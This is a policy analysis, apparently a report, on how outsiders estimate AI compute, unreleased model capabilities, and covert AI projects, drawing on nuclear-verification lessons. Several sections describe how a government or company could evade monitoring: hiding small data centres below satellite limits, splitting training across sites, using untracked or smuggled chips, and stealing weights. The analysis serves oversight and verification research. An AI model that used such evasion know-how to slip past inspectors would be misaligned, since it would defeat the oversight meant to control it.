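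These figures measure different things, though many people took them as contradictory. DeepSeek's report explicitly left out earlier research and experiments, and a company can own many more chips than it uses for one run. The reported run is also physically plausible. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable value in the model) used on each word fragment. V3 used 37 billion parameters per fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have done that in the reported chip-hours by running at about 17 percent of their top 8-bit speed. How many chips DeepSeek had in total at the time remains unknown.

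A leak in July 2026 gave outsiders some information about DeepSeek's newer hardware. According to a transcript of a private investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he compared to 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users' questions. For training large models, they estimate that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips, which would make the 16,000 equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. The transcript doesn't establish whether DeepSeek used Huawei chips for the main part of training its V4 model.

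Huawei doesn't publish its chip output. In June 2025 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later estimated about 800,000. The estimates probably differ partly because SemiAnalysis included chips that Huawei could assemble from a stockpile of parts made in Taiwan.

Analysts agree more closely about Huawei's position relative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each unit of memory, which puts Huawei's total output at about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argues that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This agreement makes the estimates more credible only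 if the two groups did not rely on the same production estimates.

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an estimated range for the number of smuggled chips, with a median of 140,000. Criminal cases confirm smuggling but can establish only a minimum number. One scheme that American prosecutors disclosed in December 2025 involved at least $160 million of chips, or roughly 5,000 chips if each cost $30,000.

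### American sites and Chinese ones

Outsiders have much better evidence about American data centers than Chinese ones, because in America they can compare satellite images with permits, utility announcements and financial filings. They have fewer documents to check the images against in China, where substations are also often inside buildings and satellites can't see them.

They are also less sure of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 Epoch revised its estimate for a Huawei data center at Wuhu. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but its estimate of computing power fell from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000. The researchers had assumed that all the chips were one Huawei model. They now think the site has three Huawei models and many H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If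 the new figure is right, the old one was 83 percent too high.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists another site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 480 H100s per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. An analyst who applied the American site's ratio to Horinger would estimate about 200,000 H100s, or 2.5 times Epoch's figure.

Official Chinese figures can also mislead readers who assume the wrong number format. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, by 2025. The target is for 32-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about 30 times more slowly than 8-bit ones. Reaching it would take about 4.5 million H100s, but someone who assumed the 8-bit format would calculate only 150,000.

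### What the lists leave out

No public list of AI data centers is complete. Epoch estimates that its own list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. Data centers below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and their combined capacity may be large. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

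The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images alone can reliably identify even a very large data center if analysts don't already know where to look. A missing site is therefore not necessarily secret, but analysts also can't rely on a list with gaps this large to rule out a hidden data center. According to *Data Centers 2026* (Data Center Richness, 2026), SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 facilities, but it sells the results, so other outsiders can't easily check them.

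For worldwide totals, chip sales are a better starting point than a count of buildings. Epoch estimates that Nvidia alone had sold chips equivalent to more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. But sales don't show where the chips went, and Epoch uses its estimates of who owns the chips to guess which ones are in a building. An error in those estimates could affect both counts.

### Training or serving customers?

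Outsiders usually can't tell from a building whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and the same site can do both. The site's owner also may not be its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a site's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can often rent its computing power remotely. In *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Measured AI estimates that xAI rents more than half of its Memphis capacity to rivals.

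The best evidence on how developers divide their computing comes from financial documents. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion. According to Downing, most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that reported figures for OpenAI suggest a roughly even split in 2025.

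Research and development also includes more than the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may take a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model. If half of a company's computing goes to research and development, and a fifth of that goes to one final run, the run uses only 10 percent of the total. Someone who assumed all the company's computing was training that model would overestimate the model's training compute tenfold.

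Thermal images from satellites may eventually show whether a data hall is running, much as warm water shows that the reactor at Yongbyon is on. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. Telling training from other work would probably require a continuous record of the site's electricity use. Large training runs can make power use rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips compute and then pause together to exchange results, whereas the power used to serve customers tends to follow the time of day. Utilities and data-center operators have such records, but outsiders seldom do.

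## Can outsiders tell what an unreleased AI model can do?

An unreleased model is one that a developer has trained and may already use internally but has not made available to the public. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power the developer has and, much less accurately, how much of it went into one model. But they couldn't work out what the model can do even if they knew the exact amount used to train it.

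### Why compute doesn't settle capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. They improve the algorithms, choose better training data, and put more work into the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on later-stage training of a smaller model. Anyone who ranked the two by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

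Estimates of how fast this happens vary a lot, though *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that are close. Epoch found that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, which makes it 2.8 times smaller each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 in *The Price of Progress* (2025). That paper measures the cost of running models, not training them, so the three estimates agree less than they appear to.

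Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho found that published estimates for the main, early stage of training ranged from about 1.1× to 300× per year. His best guess for all of training is 10× per year, with an 80 percent chance that the truth is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its headline figure on a weighted average, but the median from the same data is only 16×. The paper measures how much less compute a later developer needs to match a level that someone has already reached, so it is more useful for judging a follower than a leader's secret model.

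The range is so wide partly because developers seldom disclose training compute and because some estimates rest on a trend line fitted to a handful of models. Ho also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

One source of good data is another model. In a method called distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. An outsider who knew how much compute the new model used, but not that it was distilled, would badly underestimate its abilities.

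Suppose an outsider knows that a secret model uses methods six months ahead of the public ones. By Ho's best guess, that lead is worth 3.2 times as much computing, with a range of 1.4 to 7.1 times. The high end of the estimate for a hypothetical training run at Colossus 2 was already nearly seven times the low end. If the two errors are independent, the combined range spans a factor of about 12. The outsider also has to guess which tasks all that computing makes possible.

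A model's results also depend on how much computing power it gets while it works. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. At public prices for an existing model, finding all ten would have cost about $2,000.

A month later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it in parallel. They produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output. At the rate Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) used to price the whole effort, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times the average cost of the August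 results. That ratio is rough because the two figures use different models' prices. But a tester with a few hundred dollars can't rule out what a model might do with several million.

What a model can do also depends on its tools. Anthropic's Claude designed new proteins by operating specialized biology models that others had built. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) notes that the company let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, which is more than most protein designers can afford.

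### The gap between internal and public models in 2026

Mathematical results are the best evidence outsiders have of what unreleased models can do, because a developer can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it. The table lists the main disclosures of 2026.

| Announced | Result | Model | When the model existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Attempts at ten research problems | Internal OpenAI model | By February 20 |
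| May 20 | Conjecture about distances between points disproved | OpenAI reasoning model | By May 20 |
| August 1 | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Internal version of Astra | By August 1 |
| August 10 | Better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Unreleased research version of Claude | By August 10 |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem | New internal OpenAI model | Training began August 28 |
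| October 6 | 722 manuscripts | Same OpenAI model | Training began August 28 |
| December 2 | Invariant subspace problem | Internal Claude research model | By December 2 |

The OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof has the clearest history. The company began training it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It started work on the prize problems on September 1, found the proof on September 5 and announced it on September 8, 11 days after training began. Such a short training period suggests that OpenAI started from a model it already had. If so, there may have been no new building or chip delivery for outsiders to notice.

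Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public only in early September. Within days of that release, the best OpenAI model that outsiders could test was already behind an internal one. By October 6, that internal model had existed for at least 39 days and was still unreleased. Astra had also existed in some form for at least a month before the public could use it.

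The October release also gave a rough idea of the model's success rate. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of the problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service.

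It is harder to date a model from Anthropic's disclosures. An internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem by finding a counterexample to the claim that every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. But "internal research model" could refer to one model or several. The earlier disclosures in August and September show only that Anthropic had unreleased models well before December, and that at least one was strong in mathematics.

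### What warning did outsiders have?

Outsiders got most of their warning from the developers. Anyone who followed OpenAI's announcements knew by August 1 that its next model could settle open research problems. No outsider appears to have publicly described the stronger model before OpenAI did.

There was a leak, but it concerned work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on related problems, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on August 15. By September 1 a rumor had reached OpenAI that two of the prize problems had been solved. An outsider who heard it might have concluded that a rival had a powerful secret model, but the work had relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

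The rumor also prompted OpenAI to find out what its own model could do. Until then, the company knew that the model had improved sharply but had not tried it on the whole set of prize problems. Unlike a country's warheads, a model's abilities can stay unknown even to its developer until someone runs the right test, so even a perfectly placed informant at OpenAI on August 31 could not have reported that the model could solve Navier–Stokes. OpenAI later acknowledged that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

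### Forecasting progress is a different task

A forecast of what AI models will be able to do next year can be wrong even if no developer is hiding anything. If no model has an ability yet, no informant can tell the forecaster about it. But on September 6, OpenAI had a finished proof that the public did not know about, and a single employee could have revealed it. American analysts in the mid-1960s counted existing Soviet missile launchers accurately but forecast too few new ones.

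Forecasting public models overlaps with estimating what unreleased ones can do. If a developer usually releases its models three months after it has them working, a forecast of its public models three months from now is also an estimate of what it has today. People who underestimate the pace of progress will then underestimate unreleased models too.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models differ, even on which country has been ahead. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025"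 and that the gap had "effectively closed". In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent.

*Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, falls between the two. It puts the best American models a step ahead on key tests but finds that the gap narrowed sharply in 2025.

A 2.7 percent lead in score can also be a lead of several months. The best score on Epoch's index was 166 in September 2026, and 2.7 percent of that is about 4.5 points. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a gain of 4.5 points would take nearly four months. Stanford's 2.7 percent figure comes from a different scale, so this calculation is only an illustration.

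Gaps are also hard to measure in months, because scores jump when developers release new models. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in September. China is eight months behind if measured from the January model and two months behind if measured from the July model. A straight line between the American scores reaches 155 in April, which gives a gap of five months.

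In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed models since January. The average gap was 8 points, which should take almost seven months to close at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. Either the leading models had been improving faster than that, or the timing of releases had affected the four-month figure.

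All these figures compare public models. To get the gap between each country's best private models, an analyst has to start with the public gap, add the time American developers hold their models back, and subtract the time Chinese developers do. If the public gap is seven months, and the Americans wait three months and the Chinese one, the private gap is nine months. If those waiting times are reversed, it is five. OpenAI's disclosures give a minimum waiting time for one American developer, but there is no comparable evidence here about Chinese developers' unreleased models.

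### Can tests of public models stand in for secret ones?

Tests of public models give a lower limit on how capable a developer's best model is, assuming the developer still has its best released model. They also show the trend in capability. On Epoch's index, a secret model three months ahead of the best public one should score about 3.5 points higher. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in some individual scores, such as that of o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, whose 90 percent range is about five points wide.

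An average also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, at 167. An outsider who extended the overall trend would not have known that the next large gain would come in mathematics. Trends are least useful when progress jumps, and OpenAI described its new model's improvement as a "step change".

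Developers can run such tests on their own unreleased models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions an internal version of Epoch's index, which the company renamed the day after publication so that readers would not confuse it with the public one. Even honest scores on a private version may not be comparable with the scores outsiders know.

### Company statements as evidence

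Developers have good reasons to exaggerate, since impressive results attract customers, investors and researchers. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that he has since deleted the post. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented its attempts at ten research problems. The company thought at least five were likely correct, but it lost confidence in another after experts examined it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

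Later claims were stronger because they came with formal proofs that a computer can check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt Anthropic's proof from scratch and ran it through three independent checking programs. The proof passed all three, and the outsiders confirmed that its formal statement matched the original problem and not an easier one. A company can't fake a proof that passes these checks the way North Korea could parade a dummy missile.

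A proof is still weak evidence about how the model found it, because it doesn't show outsiders how much people helped, what the work cost or how often the model failed. A model that succeeds in ten of 12 attempts is much more reliable than one that succeeds in ten of 1,000. In October, OpenAI disclosed the number of problems attempted, after an independent group of mathematicians asked AI developers for more detail about their methods.

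The same group asked developers to stop testing private models on hard mathematics problems, because it feared a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI has said it will keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics. If developers did stop, mathematicians might get fairer access, but outsiders would lose their best evidence of what unreleased models can do.

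Company safety reports cover more than mathematics, but they come out slowly. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI's new model solved a prize problem eight days after its training began. A quarterly report could easily miss the entire time that such a model was the strongest in the world.

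Insiders are faster, but they usually know only part of the story and may not be free to talk. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it first gave its model the problem, and for some time he got no direct answer. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had typed into its coding tool. OpenAI later said this was unlikely but that it could not rule out some benefit from anonymized data.

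A company can also mislead by saying nothing. It may want to hide a method from rivals, avoid attention from regulators, or keep quiet about an ability that would help criminals.

A developer's silence is poor evidence that its model lacks an ability. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has a model with some dangerous skill. If the developer would announce such a skill half the time, silence lowers the chance to 11 percent. If the developer would announce it only one time in ten, silence lowers the chance only to 18 percent.

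## Would a secret AI project be noticed?

A government could try to hide an entire AI project, including the building and the chips. A company can't easily hide a large data center from its utility and its neighbors, but it can hide what the machines inside are doing. The nuclear record is mainly a guide to how well a government could hide an entire project.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

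| Feature | Closest weapons case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Fissile material | Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, which emit no radiation |
| Physical traces | Missile silo fields for the largest sites, centrifuge halls for small ones | A developer can improve a model without putting up a building |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Pesticide factories that could make nerve gas | Switching a chip to forbidden work takes no new pipes or ingredients |
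| People involved | The Soviet biological program, with tens of thousands of staff | AI agents can do some of the research, so fewer people need to know |
| Speed of progress | North Korea's missile tests in 2017 | A model can make a large advance within days |
| Private ownership | A. Q. Khan's smuggling network | AI developers own the finished product and sell access to it |
| Ease of copying | Bacteria regrown from a frozen sample | A copied model still needs chips to run |

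The comparison between AI and weapons programs is strongest on the scarcity of key inputs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI requires large amounts of computing, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Few companies can make the necessary chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

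But a limit on chips rules out less than a limit on plutonium does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips could have roughly as much computing power as Colossus 2. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The gap between the low and high ends of that range is nearly three times the computing power of Colossus 2.

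The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest when it comes to copying. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that this probably sped up the Soviet program only slightly, since the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years anyway. It still had to build the reactors and chemical plants to make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product.

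The incentive to steal AI models is growing. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China could not test Anthropic's Mythos model, which was then restricted, and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting model weights from foreign governments would take unprecedented security. A government with a stolen model could skip the large training run, the step outsiders are most likely to notice.

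### What inspectors could add

Most writing on secret AI projects assumes that governments have signed an agreement and will give one another some access. Outsiders today are in a much worse position.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI agreement would be no harder than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system, set up early, that they could quickly expand later. Baker considers only training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips.

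Baker's evidence is that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. Weaker ones repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although in each case someone discovered the weapons program, or the country abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. But the record would not include a program that stayed secret. Governments also strengthened nuclear inspections largely because Iraq had come close to a bomb under the old rules. If AI progress is fast enough, they may not get a similar chance to fix a weak system. Baker also expects governments to tolerate less burden from AI inspections than from nuclear ones, at least while they treat AI's risks as a low priority.

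In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024, reissued June 2025), Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for hidden data centers. They assume the violator is a well-resourced government, which they argue could probably hide a group of 5,000 chips because that many H100s need only about 6 megawatts, the power used by 5,500 American homes. The government could then link several such groups for one training run. They also argue that searching data centers would waste effort, since most have nothing to do with AI, whereas fewer than 20 factories make the chips.

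Their case depends partly on how well developers can train a model across distant sites. Google has done it at large scale, but over its own fast network. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. Scher and Thiergart reply that a determined government would accept some inefficiency. If splitting a run among 20 sites raised its cost by 30 percent, a government could easily afford it.

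A more serious objection is that tracking new chips would not cover the untracked ones already in circulation. Inspectors would have to find those when the agreement began, so they would still have to do some searching for hidden sites.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
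- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues consider activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, and think that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. The hardware-based layers can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Governments could set up the people-based layers sooner, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

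*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that many agreements could be verified even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It estimates that with a serious effort, governments could start checking compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years, partly by installing special monitoring hardware there.

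But a monitoring device covers only the chips it is attached to. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they deal more with controlling known chips than with finding hidden ones. For a site whose chips had never entered the tracking system, inspectors would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

Suppose each of those three methods has a 40 percent chance of exposing the site. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. If secrecy tight enough to defeat one method always defeats the other two, the chance is still 40 percent.

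### How small a site could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reveal data centers down to around 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Above that, a data center usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. Smaller ones can use the same kinds of cooling as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and there are many more buildings they could be mistaken for. The researchers cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

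The limit rests on a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government were trying to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, outsiders could not confidently rule out its existence, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

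*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is more hopeful about infrared images, because chips give off a lot of heat. These images would help most with large sites, which are already the easiest to find.

A site at the satellite limit could still do significant work. In 90 days at 30 percent efficiency, as assumed earlier for Colossus 2, its 10,000 H100s could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3 405B, but less than 2 percent of the hypothetical run at Colossus 2. A government could therefore probably hide a project several years behind the leaders more easily than one that competed with them.

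The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies on this difference in its *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to temporarily pause frontier AI research. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up. But 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips counted above is about 200,000, twice as many as at a site that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal.

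### Has anyone measured the chance of detection?

No one appears to have published a tested estimate of how likely outsiders would be to detect a covert AI project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including a group for detecting covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before an agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate doesn't give the chance of catching a project of a particular size.

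Chip smuggling offers a rough test of how much outsiders can detect. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China, and finds evidence for nearly 300,000. Outsiders have therefore seen nearly all of the trade if the low estimate is right, but less than a fifth if the high one is. It is also easier to find evidence of a shipment than to find out where the chips went and how they are being used.

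### What does silence show?

As with hidden weapons sites, how much silence should reassure an observer depends on the chance that someone would have noticed a real project.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret AI project, and an 80 percent chance that outsiders would spot a real one. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 contain a project, and outsiders find 80 of them and miss 20. The other 900 contain no project. Outsiders therefore find nothing in 920 cases, and 20 of those, or about 2 percent, contain a project. If outsiders would spot only 30 percent of real projects, they would miss 70, and the chance that a project exists when they find nothing would be 70 out of 970, or about 7 percent.

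| Initial probability | Chance of spotting a real project | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 41% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has a well-founded figure for the initial probability either. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports the results of a survey by the institute. Forecasters gave an average 28 percent chance that a project led by the American government would build a certain kind of advanced AI, while subject experts gave 40 percent. Those estimates cover any project led by the government, whether or not it is secret.

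If outsiders see no sign of a secret project, they should also shift their concern toward small projects. Suppose the initial 10 percent consists of a 2 percent chance of a large project, which outsiders would spot 80 percent of the time, and an 8 percent chance of a small one, which they would spot 10 percent of the time. If they spot nothing, the total chance is still almost 8 percent, and the small project accounts for about 95 percent of it.

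Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment is a mistake. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex in Beijing might house a secret AI project. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to hide any. If concealment were perfect, the lack of evidence would leave the initial probability of such a project unchanged, not raise it. Governments used similar reasoning about Iraq in 2002, when there was no program to conceal.

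### Finding a hidden project too late

A secret project may achieve its goal before outsiders find it. The median lag in finding the secret nuclear sites was about three and a half years, six times the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese public models on Epoch's index.

Better algorithms also make the project easier to hide during that time. If the computing needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart use, a model that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 10,000 in just over two years and about 2,100 after three and a half. Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of ten each year, which would reduce the number to 10,000 in one year. But the leaders would use the same improvements with many more chips, so a small hidden project could match today's models and still be far behind.

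How much delay in detection is tolerable depends on what the hidden project could gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop improving their AI, but the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up in the model. Catching up takes longer than the original six-month gap because the follower had been learning largely from the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer.

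But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. If it cheats from month 12, it needs 8.6 months, so discovering the cheating after ten months would be about six weeks too late.

The last column below shows the chance of finding the cheating in time if AI projects were discovered at the same pace as the nuclear sites. The figures are based on the assumption that the chance of discovery is the same every month and half of all projects are discovered within 42 months.

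| Cheating begins | Time needed to catch up | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pause | 12 months | 18% |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 13% |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 9% |

In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is just enough to deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating undetected, and 1.0 for cheating if the other side finds out and resumes the race. A cheater can then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from cooperating. All three chances in the table are below 32 percent.

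Past detection times for secret nuclear sites may overstate how long a secret AI project would go unnoticed, because they are based on when the public learned of each site, and governments often knew years earlier. They may also be too short, because they leave out sites that nobody has found. Outsiders discovered one of China's silo fields about four months after work began, and a very large data center would be more like a silo field than a centrifuge hall.

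Gan's 32 percent is also a low standard, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold its chance of success to 10 percent over 12 months, inspectors would need to uncover cheating after about five months on average, compared with 31 months just to deter it. The payoffs are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides some of the values behind them. He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself, although in his example the original leader still reaches the most advanced level first once it restarts. If only that final level mattered, a late discovery would do much less harm.

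### What a company could keep to itself

A company can keep its best work secret without a hidden building, because it can do the work in a data center that everyone knows about. The time outsiders take to find a secret plant is therefore a poor guide to how long this kind of secret would last.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers the extreme case, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce far more powerful models within a few months. It argues that a company might want to do this in secret, and discusses several reasons it might fail.

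A company may need customers to use its newest model in order to improve it. But in 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released, which suggests that a company can gain a short lead without such use. This doesn't show whether a company could keep improving for a year without customers.

Foreign intelligence agencies might also find out about a secret AI project, but they would have little reason to tell the public. American intelligence knew about the North Korean plant at Kangson for years before outsiders identified it. Governments could similarly know about an AI project while outside estimates remained wrong.

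Employees are probably the public's best chance of learning about a secret AI project. The essay notes that leaks become more likely as the advance gets bigger and more people know about it.

Hearing nothing about a secret AI model is weak evidence that none exists, because leading developers nearly always have something unreleased. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a company has an internal model better than its public one, and a 50 percent chance that outsiders would hear about such a model before release. If they hear nothing, the chance that it exists is still 82 percent. Silence is stronger evidence against a lead of a year or more, because so many people would know about it that word would probably get out.

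## What would make outside estimates of AI more reliable?

Outsiders estimated the American nuclear stockpile much more accurately than the Soviet one, largely because they had official totals and hints for the American one. The obvious first way to improve AI estimates is therefore a declared baseline, meaning figures and locations that a government or company discloses about itself. Other possible remedies are giving inspectors or evaluators access to the developers, giving insiders legal protection, and improving analysts' habits.

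### How the IAEA combines its evidence

According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the agency uses government declarations, its own inspectors' findings, and other material such as satellite images and scientific papers. The declarations supply the great majority of the information. Analysts check whether they are consistent with one another and with the other evidence, and raise any mismatch with the government.

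*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA collects and sorts open-source information. Software searches for news, company announcements, social media posts and journal articles, and adds new items to a database twice a day. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags and discarding irrelevant items.

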